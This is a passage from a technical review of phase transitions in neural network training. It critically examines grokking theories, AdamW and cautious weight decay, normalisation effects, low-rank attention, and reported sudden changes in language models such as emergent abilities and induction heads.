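Because this transition occurs at positive noise, it becomes sharp only as the network and the problem grow, unlike a kink in L(β).

### Is there an entropy barrier?

In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) reject the view that grokking is a first-order transition. They trained one-layer transformers on three arithmetic operations modulo 67, using half of all pairs of numbers for each. Two of the operations led to grokking, and the third was too hard to learn. For each operation, they estimated the entropy, defined here as the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test accuracy.

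Random sampling would almost never find the rare networks with low training loss, so Zhang and colleagues used Wang–Landau molecular dynamics. This method moves the weights like particles and keeps a running estimate of the entropy. It uses the estimate to push the weights away from combinations of loss and accuracy that they have already visited, until all are visited about equally often. The researchers also limited the size of the weights to keep the volume finite.

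They found no entropy barrier, which would appear as a dip in volume between memorising and generalising networks. At a given training loss, the most common networks generalised better than those reached by ordinary training. This advantage shrank when they held the norm at 30, which suppresses grokking. They compare memorisation to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass, and grokking to the glass's slow relaxation towards a more stable state.

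The result counts against a single bottleneck that the whole network must pass through. It doesn't directly contradict Rubin and colleagues, because their competing states belong to individual hidden units. If the units switch one after another, the network passes through many intermediate accuracies, and the volume need not dip at any of them. A large volume also doesn't guarantee an easy path, as the binary perceptron showed. A barrier in the loss could still separate two minima, and something must still cause the glass to relax slowly.

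Zhang and colleagues also built an optimiser from their sampling method. Networks trained with it on modular addition generalised in about the same time as those trained with the standard AdamW optimiser, almost without a delay, and often with a large weight norm. Shrinking the weights is therefore not necessary for generalisation, but it may still control the delay in ordinary training with weight decay.

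*Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) uses a similar analogy in the opposite direction. It describes grokking as a change from a high-entropy "liquid" state to a sparse, low-entropy "solid" one, while for Zhang and colleagues grokking leads to higher entropy. Both can be right, because the Ising paper measures entropy from the network's output probabilities instead of its volume in weight space. It also acknowledges that a network's entropy has no unique definition.

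### How closely a trapped linear network resembles grokking

Ersoy and Wiesner explain grokking by noise-driven escape. Of their runs, the one with 25 training examples comes closest to the original effect. Its test error stayed above the training error during the delay, then fell sharply to almost the same level. Batch noise is unlikely to have caused this escape, however.

Even if it did, the resemblance to grokking is limited. They placed the network in a state with one feature missing, whereas Power and colleagues started from random weights. The training error also fell during the escape, because the network had not yet fitted the training data. It could not have memorised them, since a linear map from two inputs to two outputs has only four adjustable numbers. With targets of variance 1 and feature strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, learning the second feature roughly halves the expected test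 error, from about 1.19 to 0.55. In Power and colleagues' division task, accuracy on new equations rose from near chance to near perfect while training accuracy barely changed.

Ersoy and Wiesner accept that their network does not memorise. They argue that memorisation may not be necessary for grokking and that the name may cover several mechanisms. The linear regression results support the idea that it covers several mechanisms. But if it does, the experiment is evidence only that trapping can delay learning, and the delay in modular arithmetic may have a different cause.

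Their account makes two testable predictions. Grokking should happen in at most as many stages as there are features, and deeper networks should take longer to grok. The linear formulas agree with the second prediction. For η = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the barrier out of the trivial solution rises from 0.0016 with three matrices to about 0.025 with four. Some of Varma and colleagues' runs had several plateaus, which fits the first prediction, but a series of increasingly efficient circuits could also produce them.

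### Does the change sharpen with system size?

A steep curve at one system size can't distinguish a transition from a smooth crossover. In March 2026, Bi, Zhang and colleagues, in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, compared systems of different sizes, a standard method in physics. Their task was addition modulo a prime p. They used p as the system size because a larger p gives a larger version of the same task, whereas changing the network's width or depth would have changed the learner. The control parameter was the fraction f of all p² sums that were in the training set.

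Their order parameter, m, measures how concentrated the activity of the network's last hidden layer is on held-out sums. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the variance in the five independent directions with the most variance to the variance in all the others. It rises when the network organises its activity into a few patterns, as it does when it groks.

The main sweep had 13 primes from 53 to 251, ten values of f and 50 random starts for each combination, which makes 6,500 runs. A second sweep had six primes up to 397 and 11 values of f between 0.36 and 0.46, for another 3,300 runs. All runs used the same two-layer transformer and lasted up to 40,000 steps.

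The rise of m with f became steeper as p grew. Bi and colleagues then calculated a quantity based on the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the averages are over random starts. Near a sharp transition, curves of U against the control parameter for different sizes should cross at nearly the same point. They crossed around f = 0.39 in the first sweep and 0.418 in the second, and the spread of the crossings narrowed from 0.057 to 0.019.

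To test for a smooth crossover, Bi and colleagues measured how the largest variance of m between random starts changed with the prime p. A power law, which grows without limit, fitted better than a curve that levels off. The difference in the Akaike information criterion, a score for comparing models, was 11.4 in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second. With one value for each prime, this means that the levelling curve's squared misfit was about 2.4 times the power law's in the first sweep and 16 times in the second. The difference was 9.2 for subtraction and 8.7 for multiplication. They conclude that the data strongly disfavour a smooth crossover.

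The order of the transition remains open. A deep negative minimum of U suggests a first-order transition. Extrapolated to infinite p, the minimum was 0.0006 ± 0.157 in the first sweep, which suggests a continuous transition, but −0.67 ± 0.11 in the second. At a first-order transition, the values of m should also form two groups, one for each state, but they formed only one, even at the two largest primes.

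| | First sweep | Second sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing point f | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Evidence against levelling off | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Minimum of U, extrapolated | 0.0006 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |
| Suggested order | continuous | unresolved |

The negative minimum is weak evidence, because U depends on where the zero of m is set. Here m = 0 means that the five largest directions hold exactly half of the variance, which has no special significance. If a fifth of the runs shared one large value of m and the rest had m = 0, U would be −0.67, but adding a constant to every m would change U without changing the transition. The test for two groups is also inconclusive, because it requires groups of similar size and could miss a one-to-four split.

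The argument against a smooth crossover has a similar weakness. In a magnet, the susceptibility is the variance of the magnetisation per atom multiplied by the number of atoms. The susceptibility grows at a transition because of that factor, as the variance does not grow. Bi and colleagues instead multiply by the number of random starts, which is always 50. Without a factor that grows with p, the susceptibility would level off at an ordinary first-order transition as well as at a smooth crossover. They may have found growth only because m, a logarithm with no upper limit, differs more between successful and unsuccessful runs at larger p. This objection does not affect the steepening or the crossings.

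The limit of 40,000 steps is a larger concern. The delay rises steeply as f falls, so below some value of f most networks will not generalise within the limit, even if they would with more training. Bi and colleagues average m over the last 1,000 steps or so to make sure it has settled, but a network can stay on a plateau for far longer before it groks. For p = 113, a boundary at f = 0.39 corresponds to about 5,000 sums. Varma and colleagues saw networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 sums generalise, after up to millions of steps. Their transformers were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the boundary is partly a limit on training time. Repeating the second sweep with ten times as many steps would show whether the boundary moves.

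### Observations that separate the accounts

The accounts differ in what they vary, and therefore in what counts as evidence for them:

| Account | Varied | What changes | Competing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, drift | Learning rate, batch size, penalty | Weight norm, over time | Not needed |
| Varma and colleagues, efficiency | Number of examples | Balance of two circuits | Two, which can mix |
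| Rubin and colleagues, equilibrium | Noise, examples, width | Overlap of hidden units with the target | Two or more, for each unit |
| Zhang and colleagues, glass | Training time | Test accuracy at a given training loss | No entropy barrier |
| Ersoy and Wiesner, escape | Learning rate, starting state | Number of learned features | Two, with a loss barrier |

The clearest way to distinguish drift from escape is by how the delay changes with learning rate and batch size. If the network drifts, halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps. If thermal noise must carry it over a barrier, halving the learning rate squares the exponential factor in the escape time. Doubling the batch size has the same effect on escape, but under drift it changes the delay little and may even shorten it. The measurements by Luo and colleagues fit drift better. However, their theory assumes small learning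 rates and large batches, where escape would be rarest, so their work doesn't settle what happens with strong noise.

Training on full batches is a more direct test because it removes batch noise. Varma and colleagues trained all their transformers on full batches, and they still grokked, so escape by batch noise can't be the general explanation. Some other disturbance might still carry a network over a barrier. In one run near the critical size, the training loss kept fluctuating and the test accuracy spiked several times, although every step used the same data.

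Coexistence and hysteresis would be evidence for a first-order transition in the number of examples. The experiments of Varma and colleagues come closest to showing this, since the outcome depended on the starting weights. An experimenter could complete the test by training a memorising and a generalising network on the same examples, with full batches, until the gradient vanishes for both. If both survive as local minima over a range of dataset sizes, and their losses cross within that range, the transition is first order. The experimenter could then measure the loss barrier along a path between them. The absence of an entropy barrier does not settle whether a loss barrier exists, because it concerns volumes and not the loss along a path.

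Checking whether the transition sharpens with size can test theories that include noise, such as that of Rubin and colleagues. It is a poor test of the zero-temperature model, because that model's jumps are discontinuous at any size. It also can't rule out drift unless the final states no longer depend on training time.

For networks with weight decay, slow drift is currently the best-supported explanation of how the delay depends on learning rate and penalty. The preference for one solution over another depends on the number of examples, and near the critical dataset size something slower than drift delays generalisation. A first-order transition could contribute to grokking there, but none of these experiments has measured two minima and the barrier between them in a network that groks.

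## Weight decay in practice: when training does not minimise the regularised loss

The transitions in β are properties of the minima of E(w) + β‖w‖², so they describe a trained network only if training ends near such a minimum. In the annealed sweeps of small networks, experimenters put the penalty into the loss and trained to convergence. Developers of large models usually shrink the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss, add layers that cancel the scale of some weights, and stop before convergence.

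### From a penalty to AdamW

Let g be the gradient of the error and r the learning rate. The gradient of β‖w‖² is 2βw, so one step of gradient descent on the regularised loss is

w ← w − r(g + 2βw) = (1 − 2rβ)w − rg.

The penalty multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below 1 at each step, hence the name weight decay. For plain gradient descent, multiplying the weights by 1 − rλ at each step is exactly the same as using a penalty with β = λ/2.

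The equivalence fails for Adam. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of the gradient and v of its square, and moves the weight by −rm/√v. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam also divides the penalty's gradient by √v. A weight whose gradients are typically 100 times as large as another's then decays 100 times more slowly.

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed taking the decay out of the division. Their method, AdamW, averages only the gradient of the error. In the form now common, its step is

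w ← (1 − rλ)w − rm/√v.

They proved that no single penalty strength reproduces this kind of decay when the divisors differ between weights. On image classification, AdamW reduced the test error by 15 per cent relative to Adam with a penalty. AdamW has since become standard for language models, with λ = 0.1 more or less the default, as Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) note in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*.

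### What AdamW minimises

When AdamW comes to rest, m/√v must equal −λw. Suppose there is no batch noise and a weight's gradient settles at a non-zero value. Then m = g and √v = |g|, so the ratio is 1 or −1 and the weight has size 1/λ. If the gradient instead tends to zero, still without noise, the ratio can settle anywhere between −1 and 1, and the weight can have any size up to 1/λ. AdamW therefore minimises the error alone, with a cap of 1/λ on the size of each weight.

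Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if full-batch AdamW converges, its end point satisfies the standard first-order conditions for this capped problem. The proof requires that the learning rates never increase and add up to infinity, and that m does not average over a longer period than v. They tested the cap on a two-layer transformer trained on a small collection of text, with λ = 1 (a cap of 1) and λ = 2 (a cap of 0.5). The largest weight was within the cap under three choices of averaging constants, but not under the common default of 0.9 and 0.999. With these defaults and the learning rate they used, a weight can stay above the cap for a long time.

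A cap can remove a first-order transition. In the chain of three weights with η = 0.8, an L2 penalty produces a jump at β = 0.295. Under the cap, the best learned strength stays at 0.8 for every λ up to 1.08. Above that, the best strength is 1/λ³, so it falls continuously and never reaches zero. It is 0.30 at λ = 1.5 and 0.13 at λ = 2.

Solutions inside a cavity of the trade-off curve are never optimal under a penalty on the norm, but they can be under a cap. In the opening example, solution C was not the best at any β, but it is the best of the three if the squared norm may be at most 8. The same reasoning applies to AdamW, although it caps individual weights instead of the norm.

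Training also no longer gets stuck at the trivial solution in this chain. The gradient of the loss is tiny near zero, but Adam divides out its size, so a weight of size σ grows by about r per step, while decay removes only rλσ.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Weight Decay*, explain that Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, limits every singular value of the matrix to at most 1/λ. In a linear network with three matrices and input variance 1, this limits each learned strength to at most 1/λ³. If the features have strengths 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, setting λ = 1.1 reduces the strongest to 0.75 and leaves the other two unchanged. An L2 penalty instead removes the weakest feature first.

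Batch noise partly restores the penalty. Xie and Li do not expect weights to reach the cap when the noise is large, because the divisor √v then reflects the size s of the noise instead of the gradient. Loshchilov and Hutter show that with fixed divisors, decay is equivalent to a penalty that multiplies each squared weight by its divisor. If the divisors equal s, the penalty strength is β = λs/2, which is 0.00005 for s = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) likewise finds that, under simplifying assumptions, AdamW has the same resting points as a loss with an L2 penalty of a different strength.

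In real training, s differs between weights and changes over time. Sweeping λ therefore does not vary β in a controlled way, and two models trained with the same λ can have very different effective penalties.

### Cautious weight decay

Chen, Li and colleagues changed the decay rule so that it no longer competes with reducing the error. Their rule shrinks a weight only when the optimiser's step, −ru, already moves it towards zero, which happens when u and the weight have the same sign. Otherwise the weight takes the step without decay.

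For gradient descent with infinitely small steps, u = g and the error changes at the rate

dE/dt = −Σ gᵢ² − λ Σ max(gᵢwᵢ, 0).

Neither term can be positive, so the error falls until g = 0, which is a critical point of the error itself for any λ. Ordinary decay can instead stop where g = −λw. There, every non-zero weight has the opposite sign to its gradient, so the cautious rule switches the decay off and training continues to a lower error.

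Once g = 0, the decay can still move the weights along a flat set of solutions, but only if no weight has to grow. For a chain of two weights with target 0.8, every pair with w₁w₂ = 0.8 fits perfectly, so keeping the fit while shrinking one weight means enlarging the other. The pair (4, 0.2) therefore stays where it is, whereas an L2 penalty would balance the two weights. The irrelevant weight in the earlier two-weight example of grokking has no gradient, so it would still decay to zero.

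The cautious rule gave a lower final validation loss than ordinary decay in language models of 338 million to 2 billion parameters, with the optimisers AdamW, Muon and Lion. The rule doesn't minimise a penalised loss, so those gains can't come from a transition in one.

### Weights before a normalisation layer

A normalisation layer rescales the numbers passing through it to a standard size. The simplest version, weight normalisation, divides a unit's weighted sum by the length of its weight vector. For the input (1, 2), two weight vectors that differ by a factor of ten give the same output:

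- w = (3, 4) gives (3 + 8)/5 = 2.2.
- w = (0.3, 0.4) gives (0.3 + 0.8)/0.5 = 2.2.

The squared norm falls from 25 to 0.25, and the function does not change. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that penalising weights that can be rescaled in this way does not make the function simpler. Shrinking them always lowers the penalty without raising the error, so the loss keeps falling as their norm approaches zero. The norm cannot reach zero, because the output is undefined at w = 0. If all the penalised weights are of this kind, the loss approaches the same lowest value at every β, so L(β) has no kinks.

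In training, the gradient stops the norm from vanishing. Rescaling w does not change the error, so the gradient is perpendicular to w and each step makes the vector slightly longer. The gradient also grows as 1/‖w‖. If G is its typical size at norm 1, a step of gradient descent adds r²G²/‖w‖² to the squared norm, while decay removes about 2rλ‖w‖². The two balance when

‖w‖⁴ = rG²/(2λ).

At this norm, the direction of w turns by about √(2rλ) radians per step. Stronger decay therefore makes the network change faster, because it raises the effective learning rate, r/‖w‖². (van Laarhoven prints this rate as proportional to √(r/λ), but the paper's other formulas give √(rλ).)

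*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) derived the corresponding values for AdamW by treating training as a random walk. With r = 0.001, λ = 0.1 and the usual momentum of 0.9, a weight vector turns by about 0.19 degrees per step, and its weights have a typical size of 0.07, far below the cap of 10. The squared norm settles in on the order of 1/(2rλ) = 5,000 steps.

Experiments support this account. van Laarhoven trained a batch-normalised convolutional network on CIFAR10 and found that the test error stayed roughly constant when the learning rate and decay were changed together to keep the effective learning rate fixed. Resetting the weights to length 1 after every step almost removed the influence of λ. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that without decay, the effective learning rate fell by a factor of 10 in the first 50 epochs. How the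 effective learning rate changed over time explained nearly all the benefit of decay for generalisation in batch-normalised networks.

In these networks, increasing λ also increases the random changes of direction from batch to batch, so λ behaves somewhat like a temperature. This differs from the effect of the penalty in the exact theory, which involves no random motion.

Normalisation also weakens the evidence from ResNet18, which Ziyin and colleagues found to collapse at large β. The standard network applies batch normalisation after its convolutions, so a penalty on those weights can't by itself make the trivial solution best. The collapse may come from the last layer, which has no normalisation after it, or from decay so strong that it removes a large fraction of each weight at every step.

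### Runs that stop early

Weight decay takes about 1/(rλ) steps to have its full effect. In a run of 20,000 steps with an average learning rate of r = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, decay alone would shrink the initial weights to 55 per cent of their size. Under gradient flow for the same amount of training, a linear network would keep 30 per cent of the initial imbalance between its layers. The final weights of such a run therefore still depend on their initial values.

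Learning-rate schedules add to the problem. Developers usually lower the learning rate r towards zero at the end of training, which also lowers AdamW's decay. This reduces the noise but can stop the weights from changing before error and decay are in balance.

The best value of λ also depends on the length of the run. Loshchilov and Hutter found that weaker decay worked best in runs with more updates. This would be surprising if all the runs had converged, because with the same data, the minimum does not depend on the length of training. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. At 20 training tokens (pieces of text) per parameter, the values of λ with the lowest validation loss were between 0.5 and 1.0. At 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 did better than both 0.3 and 1.0. The longer run also used more data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of run length.

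### A "phase transition" in sharpness

*Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of phase transition, which involves sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the error's Hessian. Gradient descent becomes unstable in any direction with a curvature above 2/r. In many networks, the sharpness rises during training until it reaches about 2/r and then hovers there, a state known as the edge of stability. Weight decay adds λ to every curvature, so the sharpness of the error should hover at 2/r − λ.

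In a small fully connected ReLU network trained on 5,000 CIFAR10 images with full batches and r = 0.02, the sharpness settled at about 80 when λ = 0.02, instead of the expected 99.98. Across 20 values of λ, it stayed near the expected level up to a critical λ, then settled at lower values as λ increased further. In convolutional networks, weight decay damped the oscillations but did not lower the sharpness level.

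They propose that fitting the data raises the sharpness, while shrinking the weights lowers it. If the second effect is strong enough, the sharpness stops rising before it reaches 2/r. This explains the lower level, but in their simplified model the oscillations should then die out. In the network with λ = 0.02, the loss kept moving up and down from step to step, so the model is incomplete.

This transition does not involve two competing minima, and the loss is still falling while the sharpness hovers. It also depends on the learning rate r. As r approaches zero, 2/r grows without bound, so gradient flow, which the exact theory assumes, has no edge of stability.

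### Products of matrices in attention

The theory may still apply where two weight matrices in a network multiply each other directly. Attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, has two such products. The first is W_KᵀW_Q, where W_K and W_Q are the key and query matrices. If x and y are the vectors for two tokens, the score xᵀW_KᵀW_Q y determines how much the second token draws on the first. The other product, of the value and projection matrices, determines what information passes between them.

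Write the key–query product as W = ABᵀ, with singular value decomposition W = USVᵀ and singular values sᵢ. Then

Σsᵢ = tr(UᵀABᵀV) ≤ ‖A‖‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because (‖A‖ − ‖B‖)² cannot be negative. Both become equalities when A = U√S and B = V√S. The smallest penalty β(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) for a given W is therefore 2βΣsᵢ, where Σsᵢ is the nuclear norm of W.

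For a new singular direction of small size s, the penalty and the reduction in error are both proportional to s. The predicted matrix is therefore low-rank, and each singular direction appears continuously rather than in a jump, as in the linear network with two matrices. Ladewig and colleagues note that this shrinking of singular values is a special case of their transitions.

Kobayashi and colleagues prove that for any differentiable error, the local minima of the L2-regularised loss correspond to those of the nuclear-norm loss, within the rank that the two factors allow. Under gradient flow, the difference between the two losses vanishes exponentially if the weights remain bounded. The pressure towards low rank can therefore start well before convergence.

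At a positive temperature, the corner at s = 0 is rounded. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) considers a Gaussian prior on both factors, which accounts for every way of factorising W, not just the one with the smallest norm. The effective penalty on W is then quadratic for small singular values and approaches the nuclear norm only for large ones. Typical singular values are about 2√(d/k) times the crossover value, where d is the width of the model and k is the number of rows in each key or query matrix. For d = 2,048 and k = 128 the ratio is 8, so the nuclear norm describes typical values well but not the onset.

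The continuous onset also assumes that the rest of the network stays fixed. Even a useful attention pattern has no effect if the value–projection product is zero. If a whole attention unit starts from zero and its benefit is proportional to the product of a key–query strength and a value–projection strength, four matrices have to grow together. The problem then has the same form as the four-matrix chain, and the onset is a jump. The nuclear-norm argument can therefore rule out a jump only when the value pathway already works.

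### Measured ranks in language models

Kobayashi and colleagues measured rank as the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95 per cent of their sum. They trained transformers with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text and varied the decay in the attention layers separately. Stronger decay reduced the rank of both products, and λ = 0.1 gave a noticeably lower rank than no decay.

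Lower rank did not clearly improve the models. The table gives their perplexity on test text, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, for different values of λ in the attention layers and in the MLP layers (the fully connected layers between them).

| λ in MLP layers | Attention λ = 0 | Attention λ = 0.1 | Attention λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
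| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

With standard errors of up to about 0.03, the best attention decay gives only a small gain. Decay in the MLP layers matters more.

They also examined the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and found that ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) was almost equal to the nuclear norm throughout its attention layers. This is consistent with the theory but weak evidence for it. The key and query matrices are much wider than they are tall, so even random matrices of that shape have nearly perpendicular rows of similar length. The two quantities would therefore be nearly equal in an untrained model too, and gradient flow without decay preserves any initial balance.

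Han and colleagues repeated the rank measurements on larger models. In an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters, the default λ = 0.1 left both products near full rank. Raising λ to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the key–query product but hardly affected the value–projection product. The earlier result at λ = 0.1 was different, but the two are compatible because the same λ can correspond to different penalties under AdamW.

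The most abrupt change appeared in the Llama-2 models. The rank of the value–projection product stayed almost constant up to λ = 1.0 and then collapsed, and performance dropped significantly. This could be a jump, but each group had at most ten models, so a steep continuous decline between two tested values would look the same. Training models at closely spaced values of λ, some from high-rank weights and others from collapsed weights, could show whether two solutions coexist.

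## Sudden changes reported in language models

Researchers who report sudden changes in language models have usually varied the model's size, the length of training, the data or a fine-tuning setting, and rarely the penalty strength β. We can't use the exact theory to predict where these changes occur, but we can still look for two signs of a first-order transition: coexisting solutions and hysteresis.

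### Abilities that appear with model size

Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities appear only above a certain model size. They plotted accuracy against the logarithm of size for several families of models. On tasks such as arithmetic and translation, the curves stayed low and then rose steeply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a model has to produce 20 correct symbols in a row. If its chance of getting each symbol right rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.99, its chance of a fully correct answer goes from 0.01 to 0.12 to 0.82. A continuous score, such as the loss per symbol, would show only the steady improvement.

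If a model really switched between two solutions, the jump would still appear after this change of score, because every quantity that differs between the solutions has to jump, including the continuous ones. However, an average over runs can be smooth even if each run jumps, since different runs may jump at different model sizes.

### Runs that split into two groups

Some abrupt rises in performance remain when it is measured with continuous scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Schaeffer and colleagues that this happens for 8 per cent of the tasks with the sharpest rises in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. The paper also points out that most scaling curves show a single training run at each model size.

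Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At each model size, they used 200 random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the runs formed one group with high accuracy and another with low accuracy. As size increased, the share of runs above 20 per cent accuracy mostly rose gradually, but the most common accuracy jumped. The two groups were still visible when the runs were scored on a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single symbol of the answer.

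A curve with one run per size can therefore jump at a more or less random size. If the chances of success at five sizes are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, the curve has a single clean jump 57 per cent of the time. In most other cases it goes up and down.

Zhao and colleagues found one abrupt change in the distribution itself. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well before most runs succeeded.

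To study a larger model with a manageable amount of computation, the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They then trained it further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, and repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 per cent exam questions, most runs scored close to zero because the models did not answer in the right format. With 10 per cent, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, every run scored around or above that level. A model three times as large needed fewer exam questions to reach it.

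At 10 per cent, the split was also visible in the log-likelihood of the answers, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001). The groups differ mainly in whether they learned the answer format, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models acquire knowledge.

In another experiment, the examples fitted two rules for turning a statement into a question, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order. When 90 per cent of the other training sentences favoured the structural rule, most six-layer models followed it on every test sentence, while some never did. The accuracies of three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70 per cent.

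Coexisting minima would produce this pattern. In the linear theory, the basins of the two solutions grow and shrink gradually, so the share of random starts that reach each solution also changes gradually, while the solutions stay distinct. But the two groups of runs may not correspond to two minima, because runs in the low group may be on a plateau that they would leave with more training, as in grokking. Even if both are minima, nobody has shown that their training losses cross. A stricter test would take a Qwen model that acquired the ability with 20 per cent exam questions and continue training it with 5 per cent. If it kept the ability, which fresh runs at 5 per cent rarely acquire, the outcome would depend on training history.

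### Induction heads

The best-known abrupt change during pretraining is the formation of induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head predicts B when A appears again. It relies on a copy head in an earlier layer, which gives each token a copy of the token before it. According to *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Olsson and colleagues named induction heads in 2022 and gave evidence from models of many sizes that they form abruptly and help models learn from examples in the prompt.

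The same paper derives when a copy head should appear in a single attention layer that must output the previous token at each position of a random sequence. The control parameter is the number of training sequences, and the order parameter is how much more attention the previous token gets than it would if attention were spread evenly. The theory is Bayesian, but in the limit it uses, finding the most probable solution corresponds to gradient flow with weight decay, so it is closely related to the zero-temperature theory.

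In the main example, even attention and copying are equally good at about 300 training sequences, and the best solution jumps from one to the other. The jump depends on softmax, the step that turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In a sequence of 25 tokens, even attention gives each token 4 per cent. Raising the previous token's score by 1 increases its share to 10 per cent, and raising the score by 3 increases the share to 46 per cent. The benefit grows roughly as the square of the share, so the larger increase brings more than 20 times the benefit for 9 times the penalty. A network with linear attention, which has no softmax, starts attending evenly at a second-order transition and then shifts gradually towards copying.

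Networks trained with Adam jumped where the theory predicts, but all the softmax runs ended in the global minimum rather than getting trapped in the other minimum. A likely reason is that the theory's two minima are minima over attention patterns. Training moves through the much larger space of weights, where there may be a way around the barrier between the minima.

In real pretraining, the timing of induction heads seems to be regular. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that a simple equation combining batch size and context size (the length of text the model sees at once) predicts when the heads form, whatever the size of the model. Whether they form depends largely on how often and how reliably pairs of neighbouring tokens recur in the data, and there is a fairly clear boundary between data that produce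 them and data that don't. Testing this boundary for hysteresis would mean taking a model that already has induction heads and continuing its training on data that don't produce them.

### A small transformer learning words

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a transition in a model with only 3.6 million parameters. The model writes one character at a time and was trained on 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. Using five seeds, they sampled 30,000 characters at each checkpoint and counted a word as correct if it occurs in the training text.

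Several measures changed together around steps 230 to 250 of 600. The average correct word grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell. The number of different correct words took longer to rise, accelerating between steps 250 and 400. The training and validation losses stayed smooth.

Hong and Hong's main order parameter is the index of dispersion D, which is the variance of the number of correct words in a 21-word window divided by its mean. Rare independent events follow a Poisson distribution, for which D = 1. During training, D fell from about 1 to a lower value for correct words and rose from a low value to about 1 for incorrect ones. They see this swap as a sign of new order in the text.

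However, a count that can't exceed 21 isn't Poisson. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the count has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p), so

D = 1 − p for correct words, and D = p for incorrect words.

As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, D falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones. Rising accuracy alone therefore explains why the two values swap. The second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a Poisson distribution, would rise from about 0.003 to 0.7 for correct words over the same range, so the two measures are not independent evidence. Only the brief peaks near step 250 need another explanation. Text that alternates between good and bad stretches might produce them, because the alternation increases the variance.

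Hong and Hong interpret the temporary rise in incorrect words as a barrier crossing. They describe such a pattern as diagnostic of a first-order transition, although they leave the order of their own transition to future work. But a barrier is a rise in loss, and the loss curves showed no such rise. The increase in incorrect words could also occur without a barrier, because a model that has just begun to combine letters will produce a wider variety of incorrect words than one that mostly writes single letters.

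They base this interpretation on the grokking theory of Rubin and colleagues, but their summary differs from the original. They say that a memorising minimum and a generalising minimum exchange stability as regularisation or training time increases, and that simulations show hysteresis. In the original, the minima belong to individual hidden units, and the control parameters are the noise, the number of examples and the width. Rubin and colleagues didn't test for hysteresis. They did track test loss over seven million epochs in networks of three widths, and it dropped late and sharply in the narrowest, but their theory doesn't cover this change over time.

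### Inside a larger model

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 19 checkpoints from one training run of Pythia-1.4B, an openly released model with 1.4 billion parameters. At each layer, the model represents each token in a document as a list of numbers, and the paper uses two measures of these representations. The first is how far the document's average representation lies from that of other documents, relative to the spread within the document. The second is the effective number of directions in which the document's token representations vary.

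Eight trained models from five architecture families all settled in the same small region of the map that these two measures define. Most of 156 networks with random weights drifted away from that region across layers. In Pythia, almost none of the deep-layer states were inside the region at training step 256, but the vast majority were by step 512.

There were no measurements between those steps, so the change may have taken anywhere from one step to about 250. The share of points inside a region can also change quickly when a cloud of points moves steadily across the border, which is the weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. The inertia coefficient, which measures how much the movement from one layer to the next depends on the previous movement, is a better sign of an abrupt change because its calculation doesn't use the border. It dropped to near zero in the same interval,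 but the rate at which neighbouring paths converge changed without a jump.

Song and colleagues also mark a "coexistence band" on their map, where points from trained and untrained networks overlap. This overlap is different from the same network having two possible solutions at the same setting, which a single run can't reveal.

### Fine-tuning

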